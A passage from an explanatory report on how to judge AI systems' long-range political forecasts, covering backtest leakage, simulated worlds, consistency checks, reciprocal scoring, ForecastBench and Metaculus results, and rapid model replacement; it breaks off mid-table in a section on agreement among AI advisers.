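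One proposal is to use only questions for which the researchers could have confirmed every possible answer by the date of the test. The question about Sudan would qualify if it asked about a civil war before 2024.

### One period is one draw

A backtest without any leaks can still rank the wrong model first, because the questions usually come from a single period. Suppose researchers give several models only information available in September 2024 and ask them about American politics in 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election. A model whose forecasts assume the right winner by luck can score higher than a better model whose forecasts allow for both results.

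Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden coin. If it lands heads, each event has a two-thirds chance of happening, and if it lands tails, each has a one-third chance. The honest forecast is 50% for every event, which earns a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). A gambler who says 67% for every event expects to score 0.22 if the coin lands heads and 0.33 if it lands tails. Her average is worse, at 0.28, but half the time she beats the honest forecaster. If researchers test twenty models, the one with the best score may only have gambled on the right result. To find out, they would need to test the models over several separate periods, each with a new starting date.

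New models can also be backtested only over shorter and shorter periods, because their training cutoffs have moved closer to their release dates and developers replace them sooner. A backtest of the latest model may cover only a few months, so it can't show how well that model predicts ten years ahead.

### Disguising the event

Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SocietyBench*, tried to make old events usable as tests by disguising them. They built timelines of five real stories, including a conflict between the United States and Iran, the American attempt to ban TikTok, and President Trump's tariffs. They replaced every name and moved all the dates in a story by the same number of days, up to 180 in either direction. They released a timeline only once none of three language models could identify the event. At 25 points in each story, they asked six other language models what would happen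 next and when.

The overall score runs from 0 to 100, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything and guesses middling dates gets about 50. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first with 75.0, and the other five models scored between 63.4 and 70.6. On the yes-or-no questions, a rule based only on how often similar events had happened earlier in the story scored 53.8, well below the weakest model's 62.5. The researchers scored these questions by the size of the gap between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggerated forecasts, but the models ranked in the same order under the Brier and logarithmic scores.

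When the researchers put the real names and dates back, scores on the yes-or-no questions rose by an average of only 1.0 point. They conclude that memory had not helped much. But the difference would also be small if the models had already recognised the disguised stories and so gained nothing from the names. The checks by the three auditing models make this less likely, though a forecaster might get some help from a half-remembered pattern without being able to name the event.

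The 25,364 yes-or-no questions cover only five stories, so the effective number of observations is far smaller. GPT-5.5 was 21.4 points ahead of the Chinese model Kimi-K2.5 at predicting dates in the tariff story, but 3.8 points behind it in the story about a harassment dispute at a university library in Wuhan. The disguise also removes knowledge that a client would want an adviser to use. Someone seeking advice about Iran needs a forecaster who knows Iran, but these scores measure how well a model reasons about a country it isn't supposed to recognise.

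### Models that have read nothing recent

A more thorough way to prevent leakage is to train a new model only on text from before a chosen date. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents a family of small models with a cutoff in each year from 2013 to 2024. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918 and lists several other families, including one with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946.

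One of the larger models of this kind is talkie, trained on English text from before 1931. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) measures how poorly the model predicted the wording of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The prediction error rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Researchers could use a model like this to make forecasts 25 or 50 years ahead and score them immediately, which no other kind of backtest allows.

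Later information is hard to keep out of even these models' training data. Old books come with modern introductions, and libraries sometimes record the wrong date. An earlier version of talkie could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name laws he had signed. The current version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Scanning also introduces errors. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google".

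A rise in surprise after the cutoff doesn't prove that the cutoff worked. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a paper on a model of classical Chinese, compared each model's surprise with a modern model's on histories of the years before and after 1840. This relative surprise was about 9% higher for the later years even in a model whose training text included the history used in the test. The later chapters may simply be harder for models of older text to predict.

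These models are also weaker than the ones people use for advice. Levine and colleagues trained a twin of talkie on the modern web, using the same design and amount of computing. The twin did better on standard tests, and removing questions that made no sense in 1930 closed only about half of the gap. The gap is smaller for models with recent cutoffs. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reports models that came within a few percentage points of unrestricted ones on common benchmarks, but they had at most 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the unrestricted models were small too. A good record from a model of this size is weak evidence about the much larger model a client would consult.

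An early training cutoff also doesn't stop questions from revealing information about later events. Asking a model with a 1930 training cutoff whether Germany will be divided already suggests that division is a possibility. And all forecasts made from 1930 cover the same depression and world war, so testing fifty models with that cutoff would still test them on only one history.

### Worlds that can run a thousand times

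Researchers can rerun a simulation to see what else could have happened. In 2017 IARPA, the intelligence research agency behind the Good Judgment tournament, proposed rerunning games of Civilization, in which rival nations grow, trade and fight, to score people's forecasts about what might have been. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to 24 language models, using three simulators: Micropolis, a version of the city-building game SimCity; FreeCiv, which is modelled on Civilization; and Starsim, which simulates the spread of disease.

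The researchers paused each world at a certain point and wrote a report on its condition. The models read the report and forecast what would happen next. The researchers then replayed each world 1,000 times from that point with different random events. If a plane crashed in 30 of the replays, the true probability of a crash was about 3%.

Because the researchers know the true probability, they can score a forecast by its squared distance from that probability, without waiting for outcomes. This removes most of the luck from scoring. A forecast of 70% when the true probability is 60% gets a penalty of 0.01. In the real world, it would take about 784 evenly balanced questions to tell a forecaster who was always ten points off from one who always gave the true probability.

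The models overestimated the probability of rare events. Micropolis supplied 940 questions about events with a true probability of 5% or less, averaging 1.5%. The 24 models' average forecasts for these events ranged from 5% to 30%, and more capable models overestimated less. Answering 5% every time would have beaten all of them, but only someone who already knew that every event on the list was rare could choose that rule. A fairer rule, based on how often the same events happened in other cities, did worse than 16 of the 24 models.

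The models did worse at the strategy game FreeCiv. On 750 questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%, no model beat the base rate from other games. The base rate's average penalty was 0.074, and the best model's was 0.103. The base rate is hard to beat because it draws on thousands of replays that the models never saw. But the models also had trouble telling likely events from unlikely ones. The correlation between their forecasts and the true probabilities was at most 0.27, compared with 0.47 for the base rate.

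In another test, the researchers revealed one true fact about the later part of a game and asked the models to revise their forecasts. When the fact mattered, the models revised in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But the revisions were often too large or too small, and on average the models' scores did not improve. Political advice depends on such revisions when a client asks what a new treaty or resignation changes.

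The models also underestimated how large outcomes would be. A 75th-percentile forecast is a number that the forecaster thinks the outcome has a 25% chance of exceeding. When the models forecast 150 turns ahead in FreeCiv, outcomes exceeded this number 55.8% of the time on average. Lee and colleagues looked for the same mistake in real data and found it in American measles records, using 1,339 combinations of state and season from 1928 to 1962. When the models forecast 20 weeks ahead, the number of cases exceeded their 75th percentile 82.3% of the time.

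This is useful evidence that a mistake models make in a game can also appear outside it. But most quantities in FreeCiv grow quickly after the turn at which the researchers paused the game, and the measles forecasts began at the start of a season, so both tests may show only that models underestimate rapid growth. That would matter for advice about epidemics or inflation, but much less for advice about who will win an election.

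Simulations can also show what would have happened otherwise. In Starsim the researchers replayed the same epidemic with and without a vaccination campaign, so they could score forecasts of both. A minister choosing whether to raise the minimum wage can never check both of her adviser's forecasts this way. All 23 models with complete answers did better than a rule that ignored the vaccine. For the epidemic without vaccination, only 7 of 24 models beat standard epidemic equations that used only the figures in the report.

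These results probably understate what the models can do, because the researchers chose the lowest reasoning setting wherever they could. The models also had only a written report, while the true probabilities depend on everything in the simulator's memory, so even an ideal forecaster could not have reached a penalty of zero. The equations show that this missing information doesn't explain all of the models' errors on epidemics.

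The larger doubt is whether skill at forecasting a game carries over to a society. FreeCiv's rules stay the same from one replay to the next, and unlike people in a real society, its computer players never read the forecasts or change the constitution. The 24 models' scores correlated strongly with two live leaderboards of AI forecasting and weakly with a third, but after Lee and colleagues controlled for the models' general ability, none of the three correlations was clearly different from zero. A client can use a simulation to catch a forecaster's bad habits, such as exaggerating rare disasters, but a good score doesn't show that the forecaster understands real parliaments.

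### Checking whether forecasts fit together

Some errors are visible without any outcome, real or simulated. If a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the next presidential election, at least one figure is too high. If she were willing to bet at those odds, someone could sell her two contracts for 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the Democrats win and the other paying $1 if the Republicans win. The seller would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1.

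Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a score in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They took a forecasting question, had a language model write logically related ones, and put each to the forecaster separately. The score is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers, which is zero if the answers are perfectly consistent.

They used ten such checks. One of the most informative involves conditional forecasts. Suppose a forecaster says there is a 40% chance that the government falls this year, and a 70% chance that the opposition takes power if it does. The chance that both happen must be 0.40 × 0.70, or 28%. If she puts that chance at 15% when asked directly, she has contradicted herself.

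To see whether consistency goes with accuracy, the researchers took questions whose answers they already knew and put them to eight language models from 2024, with different prompts. The table shows how strongly contradictions correlated with worse Brier scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the consistency check ranked forecasters almost perfectly, and 0 would mean that it was useless.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions written from news |
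|---|---|---|
| Chance of A, times chance of B if A happens, equals chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chance of both A and B fits the chance of each | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Same question in different words gets the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Chances of "yes" and "no" add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Chance of A or B fits the chance of each | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check did well on both sets of questions, so its success is probably not due to chance. Two other checks had correlations with the wrong sign on the news questions. Some of the correlation between the checks and the Brier scores also arises because models that are better at one task tend to be better at others. The models' error rates on a general-knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores, not far below those of the combined checks.

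Making a forecaster more consistent does not necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a system that adjusted a model's answers to make them more consistent with one another. Consistency improved on the checks used in the adjustment, but not reliably on the others, and the system's Brier scores, which measure accuracy, did not reliably improve. A forecaster could also pass several of the checks by answering 50% to every question.

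Marta passes one of the ten tests. She is 70% confident that the reform will do harm, and she gave the democracy index a 36% chance of falling. Her confidence should rise to 88% if the index falls and drop to 60% if it doesn't. Weighted by their chances, those two figures average 70%, as they should. But she calculated them with Bayes' theorem, which guarantees that result. A supporter of the reform who started at 10% and used the same formula would pass too, though he and Marta can't both be right about the reform.

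The method is most attractive for forecasts that nobody can score yet. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on questions whose answers will be known by 2028. A client could use such checks today to reject an adviser who contradicts herself, but not to decide which of two consistent advisers to believe.

### How a small risk grows over a century

Long-range advice often involves a risk that returns every year, and people make predictable mistakes in adding it up. If the chance of an event is f each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is

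1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

Tetlock and colleagues use nuclear war as their example. If the risk is 1% each year, the chance of a century without nuclear war is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%, so the chance of at least one war is 63.4%. Adding up the yearly risks wrongly gives 100%, and averaging them wrongly gives 1%.

| Period | Correct | Adding | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.9% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 years | 9.6% | 10% | 1% |
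| 25 years | 22.2% | 25% | 1% |
| 100 years | 63.4% | 100% | 1% |

Adding gives nearly the right answer over a few years, so this mistake shows up only over long periods. A client can catch either mistake by asking an adviser for a ten-year estimate and, later in the conversation, a hundred-year one.

Tetlock's group used the formula to work out what each person's five-year forecast about nuclear weapons or borders implied for 10 and 25 years. A 10% risk over five years, for example, implies a 41% risk over 25 if it stays constant. The actual forecasts differed by 8 percentage points on average from these figures, and by 10 points from what adding up the five-year risks would give. Most people who started at 10% or more raised their forecasts too little for the longer periods. The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula, and they were also the more accurate group on nuclear weapons.

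The same check is possible for the 1997 forecasts of nuclear war, whose outcomes will not all be known until 2097. The table shows what each group's average ten-year forecast implies for longer periods if the risk stays constant.

| Period | Specialists' forecast | Implied by their 10-year forecast | Others' forecast | Implied by their 10-year forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | | 13% | |
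| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 years | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The specialists' averages fit together well and the non-specialists' don't, but this doesn't prove that the non-specialists reasoned badly. Some may have expected the danger to fade. A group's average can also break the rule even when each member's forecasts follow it. If half of a group sees no risk and the other half sees a 26% risk over ten years, the average is 13%. The second half should then give 95% for a century, which makes the average 48%, close to the 42% that the non-specialists gave. The check is fairer when applied to one person's forecasts.

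A consistency test also doesn't show whether the starting figure is right. A forecaster who puts the yearly risk at 0.1% and the risk over a century at 9.5% passes, and so does one who says 1% and 63.4%.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Scoring a forecast against other forecasts does test the starting figure in some way. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose dividing people with good track records into two groups that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer she gets. The organisers can pay her as soon as the forecasts are in, even if the question is about the next century or a policy that nobody will adopt.

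Forecasters who are rewarded only for agreeing with each other won't necessarily try to find the truth. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next hundred years. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. If they earn a prize only for agreeing, all three outcomes are stable, because anyone who departs from the shared answer loses the prize. But if Anna always does the serious work, and the others know this and expect careful work to lead everyone to the same figure, Bob and Charlie can win only by doing the work too.

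The researchers tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people who forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather, for the end of that month. They told one group that prizes would go to the best Brier scores, a second (the reciprocal group) that prizes would go to those closest to a panel of superforecasters, and a third that winners would be chosen at random. The first two groups had almost identical median errors, −0.53 and −0.52 on a scale where lower is better, while the third group's was −0.34. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group.

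So people worked about as hard to match a panel's forecasts as they did to predict the actual outcome. However, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that these participants were predicting experts who had already proved themselves, rather than one another, which removes the danger that everybody settles on an answer that takes little effort. The questions also resolved within four weeks, and superforecasters were known to forecast well over that period.

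In a second study, two teams of about a dozen top forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under each of 13 policies. The researchers told them to assume that the government adopted the policy immediately and that nothing else changed, so that they would not treat its adoption as a sign of a bad epidemic. The forecasters came to similar conclusions, and Karger and colleagues say that the resulting recommendations hold up in hindsight. The agreement is weak evidence, since the forecasters were paid to agree. But the method ranked the policies while the government could still use the ranking, and scoring each policy against outcomes would have required observing the same country under all 13.

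### Finding good forecasters sooner

Organisers can use similar methods to find skilled people quickly. According to *the forecasting proficiency test*, a blog post by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, it takes roughly 100 questions to separate consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones, which took the project nine months. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* reports that researchers can pick out talented forecasters before any question has resolved, by measuring how close their forecasts are to those of their peers.

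Scoring forecasters against the crowd's forecast is faster than waiting for outcomes because the crowd's forecast is much less noisy than an outcome. *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of the inefficiency of ordinary forecasting competitions to the noise in outcomes. Suppose the true chance of an event is 70%, Alice says 70%, and Bill says 55%. On evenly balanced questions, detecting a 15-point error takes about 350 outcomes. If the crowd says 68%, Alice's squared distance from it is 0.0004 and Bill's is 0.0169, so a single question is enough to rank Alice above Bill.

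But if the crowd's forecast is 50%, Alice's distance is 0.04 and Bill's is 0.0025, so the method ranks Bill higher. It ranks them correctly only when the crowd's forecast is above 62.5%, the midpoint between theirs. If the crowd makes the same kind of mistake on every question, adding questions only makes the organisers more confident that Bill is better.

### Paying people to share a mistake

Reciprocal scoring has the same weakness, and it also discourages forecasters who know better from saying so. Suppose the true risk of a coup is 30%, and one forecaster has worked this out, but everyone else on both panels has read the same reassuring reports and will say 10%. That forecaster will score better by also saying 10%, because forecasters are scored on how closely they match the other panel.

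| What she reports | Expected Brier penalty | Penalty for distance from the other panel |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 0 |

If her score depends on the outcome, she should say 30%. If it depends on the other panel, she should say 10%, and the client never hears the warning. Karger and colleagues recognise this danger, and for private information they recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of discovering the same report, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This calculation fails if the members all read the same sources, because their chances are then not independent.

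They rely on choosing people with strong records, whom nobody would expect to be biased, to guard against a shared bias. Such people can still make the same mistake, as the superforecasters of 2022 did about AI at the Mathematical Olympiad. If the organisers had scored participants by their distance from the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3%, someone who said 2% would have been among the best on that question, and someone who said 50% among the worst.

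Panels of AI systems may be especially prone to this. Levine and colleagues note that modern language models are closely related, because they were all trained on the web or on one another's output. If ten models' errors had a correlation of 0.5, their agreement would carry less information than agreement between two independent forecasters.

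## What the forecasting records of AI systems show

AI systems have also made many thousands of forecasts about events that had not yet happened, so the answers could not have leaked. By late 2026 the best systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. Almost none of their forecasts for more than a year ahead have resolved.

### How ForecastBench works

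The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a public test that ranks AI systems against one another and against people. Software collects questions every night from nine sources (Karger, Chen and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2024). The organisers release a new set every two weeks, and developers have 24 hours to submit their systems' answers.

Half of the 500 questions in each set are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. One was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties between June and September 2025. The other half are dataset questions, which software generates from templates and regularly updated statistics. One was whether riots in the Philippines would become more frequent than their average over the past year. A dataset question can require up to eight forecasts,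 for dates from seven days to ten years ahead.

The overall score gives the two halves equal weight. New entries wait 50 days before they join the main leaderboard, because the institute found that it needs about that much data to estimate their accuracy, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

The human comparison comes from a single round. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that 39 superforecasters answered 200 questions between them on 21 July 2024, and that their median forecast was clearly more accurate than the forecasts of the best AI system of the time.

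AI systems have since answered different questions, so the institute adjusts scores for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the Brier score that the market price would have received on the day the forecasts were due. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on their resolved market questions and the market scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173 (lower is better). Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute uses a statistical model to estimate each question's difficulty from how well all the entrants did. Recent systems have no questions in common with the superforecasters, so the institute compares them using older models that answered some of the same questions as each group.

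### The parity result

In October 2025 the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had an adjusted Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. Bastani and his co-authors extended the trend in a straight line and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026.

It seems to have happened slightly sooner. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. It also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no system had done before.

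| System | p-value |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 0.41 |
| xAI (two entries) | 0.16 and 0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

Each p-value is the chance of a result at least this far from equality, in the direction tested, if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. None is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the data don't rule out equal accuracy. But a test with too little data can miss a real difference. On market questions alone, the ranges Dominus published imply a standard error of about 0.012 for the gap between Cassi and the superforecasters. A true gap of 0.02, as large as GPT-4.5's deficit in 2025, would then reach significance only about half the time.

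The institute lists similar caveats. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and the statistical link to them becomes less reliable with time. It thinks the results fit parity better than an AI lead. It planned a new superforecaster round for the fall of 2026 but does not appear to have published any results by early December. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July result on 19 November.

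### Objections to the human baseline

Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's tournament team and sells superforecasters' predictions, objected within days. Its *Not So Fast* argues that the institute compared AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts from two years earlier. Those forecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although superforecasters do better in teams. An earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, notes that about eight superforecasters answered each question, while the company normally uses at least 16. Developers have also had two years to study the templates behind the dataset questions.

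The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but early claims of AI success had indeed proved fragile. In March 2026 four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard, which counts only dataset questions. By mid-April three of them ranked below the superforecasters. Some superforecasters had warned about this in a survey by the institute. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one as pointing out that if enough systems are tested, some system will eventually beat the human score by chance.

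Others think the comparison is biased towards the humans. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 post objected that it compared a single model with the median forecast of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member's forecast. The objection applies less to Cassi's system, which is made up of several models.

### Copying the market

Entrants on the main leaderboard can see market prices from ten days before their forecasts are due, so they can do fairly well on market questions by copying those prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and it gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment complained that nobody had checked whether the new leaders were copying prices.

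Dominus examined 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions. The analysis uses the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so that perfect foresight scores 100 and answering 50% every time scores 50.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| The institute's test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The institute's test models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
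| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Nearly all the apparent skill of the institute's test models came from the market price they were given, and their forecasts would have been more accurate if they had simply repeated it. The models had no access to news, so systems that search the web may forecast much better than they did when no price is available. A client should still ask how accurate a system is without a price, because most questions that governments need answered have no market.

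Of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market. After Dominus corrected for running so many tests, none did significantly better. Both comparisons used the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was more accurate than the older price that entrants saw, so an entry could fail the test while improving on the older price in its prompt. But three-quarters of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no better than someone who had copied the older price.

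The finding that nobody beat the market is weaker. After correction for 527 tests, a single winner would need a p-value below about 0.0001, but the method Dominus used could not produce one below 0.0005, so one superior entry could never have passed. Cassi's system had a p-value of 0.004 and the superforecasters 0.017. Other people had already singled out these two, so it is fair to judge them without the correction. By that standard, both probably have information that the market lacks.

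The Financial Times tried a different comparison in July 2026, using the US Federal Reserve's past interest rate decisions. By Good Judgment's account, the AI system only matched the market and, according to its written reasoning, relied heavily on market trackers. Good Judgment says its superforecasters beat both. In September 2025 they put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, compared with the low 90s for the market. The Fed did cut rates, but this is only one forecast.

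### Live contests with professionals

Metaculus avoids the problem of the old baseline by having people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. In its FutureEval contests, ten professional forecasters with excellent records compete against a team of the ten best bots. Metaculus picks the bots by their results on other questions and hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) gives the spring results, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the latest ones.

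On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability they gave the actual outcome to the probability the professionals gave it. A score of zero is a tie. The last column below shows what each average score would mean if the professionals had given the actual outcome a 70% probability.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% range | Bots' equivalent of 70% |
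|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 62.5% |
| Autumn 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 64.0% |
| Early 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 58.6% |
| Spring 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 | 69.8% |

The professionals beat the bots every season, but their last two wins were well within the range expected from chance. (The range for summer 2026 is an estimate from the published p-value of 0.935.) In the spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots' wins tended to be by larger margins. Individual professionals still took nine of the top ten places in the spring and six in the summer.

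Good Judgment cited the professionals' large lead on Metaculus in July, before the spring results came out. That lead has now almost disappeared. Good Judgment's complaint about the 2024 baseline is therefore weaker, because a contest with a live human team produces much the same result as ForecastBench.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everybody. In August 2026 they held five of the top ten places, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) calls such results more like exhibition matches than strict contests. He works with Preseen, one of the companies that enter bots, but a year earlier he had written that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

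### How far ahead the scored questions reach

All the questions in Metaculus's spring contest resolved between January and May 2026, so no forecast covered more than about five months. ForecastBench has questions about longer periods, but most of them have not resolved yet. Cassi's entry almost certainly made its first forecasts on 10 May 2026, because its name includes that date and it first outranked the superforecasters on market questions exactly 50 days later.

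| Horizon of dataset question | Superforecasters' first answers due | Cassi's first answers due |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | July 2024 | May 2026 |
| 30 days | August 2024 | June 2026 |
| 90 days | October 2024 | August 2026 |
| 180 days | January 2025 | November 2026 |
| 1 year | July 2025 | May 2027 |
| 3 years | July 2027 | May 2029 |
| 5 years | July 2029 | May 2031 |
| 10 years | July 2034 | May 2036 |

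When the institute announced parity on 16 July 2026, it could have scored this entry's dataset forecasts only at horizons of a week or a month. Even the superforecasters have no results on dataset questions with horizons beyond one year. Market questions can run longer, but 33 of the 90 in the superforecasters' set were still open after two years. Under the benchmark's original rules, the organisers score forecasts on open market questions provisionally by their distance from the crowd's current forecast. This has the same weakness as reciprocal scoring, because everybody may be wrong together.

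These records therefore provide no direct evidence about a five-year claim, and ForecastBench has no twenty-year questions. A client can use the records to reject a system that forecasts badly even a month ahead. To believe any system's forecast for 2046, she would have to assume that the skill it showed on shorter-range questions extends to twenty years.

Skill at forecasting one subject does not always carry over to another. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress in AI and found that superforecasters had underestimated it more than AI experts had, despite the superforecasters' better record on world events. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year. In November a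 mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of one, the Riemann hypothesis (AI Forecast Ledger, *The Wire*, 2026). One such surprise could be bad luck, but forecasters have underestimated AI year after year.

Advice also depends on conditional forecasts, where the evidence is older and less favourable. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to would not guess whether the systems had since overtaken the average smart person, but they thought top superforecasters were still ahead. A new test was some months away.

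### Training on questions that have resolved

Developers can use resolved questions to train a model as well as to test it. They collect questions asked after the model's training text ends, along with news from before each outcome. For each question, the model writes its reasoning and a probability several times. A program scores each attempt against the outcome, and training then makes the model more likely to reason in the ways that scored well. In another version, the model produces two answers, and training makes it more likely to give answers like the one closer to the outcome.

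This training can help a small model considerably. The company Lightning Rod used it on a model with 32 billion parameters, which scored 0.179 on Metaculus questions it had not trained on. A general model seven times as large scored 0.211 (lower is better). Another company, Mantic, trained an open model this way, and it matched Google's Gemini 3 Pro in a backtest.

The method needs a great many questions, because a single outcome is noisy evidence. The questions must also resolve quickly. Suppose a model's training text ends a year before the developers train it on forecasting, and people write new questions at a steady rate during that year.

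| Horizon | Share of questions that resolve in time |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 98% |
| 1 month | 92% |
| 6 months | 50% |
| 1 year or more | 0% |

Some questions with distant deadlines resolve early, but usually because the event happened, as with the backtest question about civil war in Sudan. A model trained on coup questions that resolved early would learn to expect coups too often. Developers could avoid this by taking an old model whose training data ends in 2019 and training it on questions asked in 2020 and settled by 2025. But that model would be weak, and it would have learned from a single five-year period that began with a pandemic.

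Some habits a model learns from short-range questions, such as looking up base rates and avoiding overconfidence, should be useful at any range, but others could make long-range forecasts worse. The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots says that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. Suppose a ruling party has a 1% chance of losing power each month. A model that always predicts no change will be right 99% of the time about the next month. But the party has a 91% chance of losing power at least once over twenty years, so predicting no change over that period would usually be wrong.

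Nobody has yet shown that training on questions that are settled soon improves five-year forecasts. Lightning Rod's model reached first place in a live forecasting contest, but the questions were about sports, where results arrive within days.

### A new version every few months

Even if a model is good at five-year forecasts, its developer will probably have replaced it long before anyone can find out. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so nobody could score a five-year forecast from it until March 2028. GPT-5 made its first forecasts on ForecastBench in August 2025, and by November 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.6 and 6.2, about one new version every three months. According to AI Forecast Ledger, Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash in August 2026, three weeks after Gemini 3.6 Flash. The older model had a successor before it could have completed ForecastBench's 50-day wait.

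A client in 2031 will be able to score the five-year forecasts that GPT-6.2 makes today, but she will want advice from a system about twenty versions newer. Suppose each replacement has a 90% chance of preserving GPT-6.2's skill at long-range forecasting, and that the skill never returns once lost. The chance that it survives twenty replacements is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If each replacement has a 99% chance of preserving it, the figure is about 82%. The old record is therefore useful to the client only if she has good reason to think that each replacement is very likely to preserve the skill.

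A newer version of a model may not forecast better, even though newer versions are usually better at most tasks. When Metaculus gave many models the same prompt in the spring of 2026, GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 and the newer GPT-5.2 scored 8.6, though luck could explain the difference. The settings mattered at least as much as the version, since GPT-5.1 scored only 4.6 when it did less reasoning. Outside developers could also change their bots during the contest, so one season's score may combine the results of several different systems.

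To help clients judge whether an old version's record applies to its replacement, developers could have both versions answer the same long-range questions before the switch. The old record is some evidence about the new version if the two give nearly the same probabilities for similar reasons, but hardly any if the old version gives 20% and the new one gives 60%. Developers could also keep every version's forecasts and check whether the versions that did best over one year also did best over five. ForecastBench's archive will allow a first check of this kind in 2029, but all the versions from 2024 will have faced the same five years, so the result will come from a single sample of history.

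A client could instead keep one open-weight model running unchanged for five years, since nobody can withdraw a model whose files she has. The model would then have a five-year forecasting record, but it would probably be much weaker than the other systems available to her, and she would still have to give it five years of news.

### When several AI advisers agree

A client who can't check a forecast may ask other AI systems for a second opinion. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* did this with the question of whether Americans will catch half as many colds by 2040. One company's system gave a 7% chance, another's gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The agreement is less reassuring than it seems, because all three may have started from the same facts.

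Suppose a client thinks a reform is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, and consults ten AI advisers that each judge such questions correctly 80% of the time. One adviser's warning should raise her estimate of the chance of harm from 50% to 80%. Warnings from the other nine should add less if the advisers often share one judgment, right or wrong, because they have the same training or have read the same pages.

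| How often all ten share one judgment | Her confidence after ten warnings |
|---|---|
| Never | Over 99.99% |
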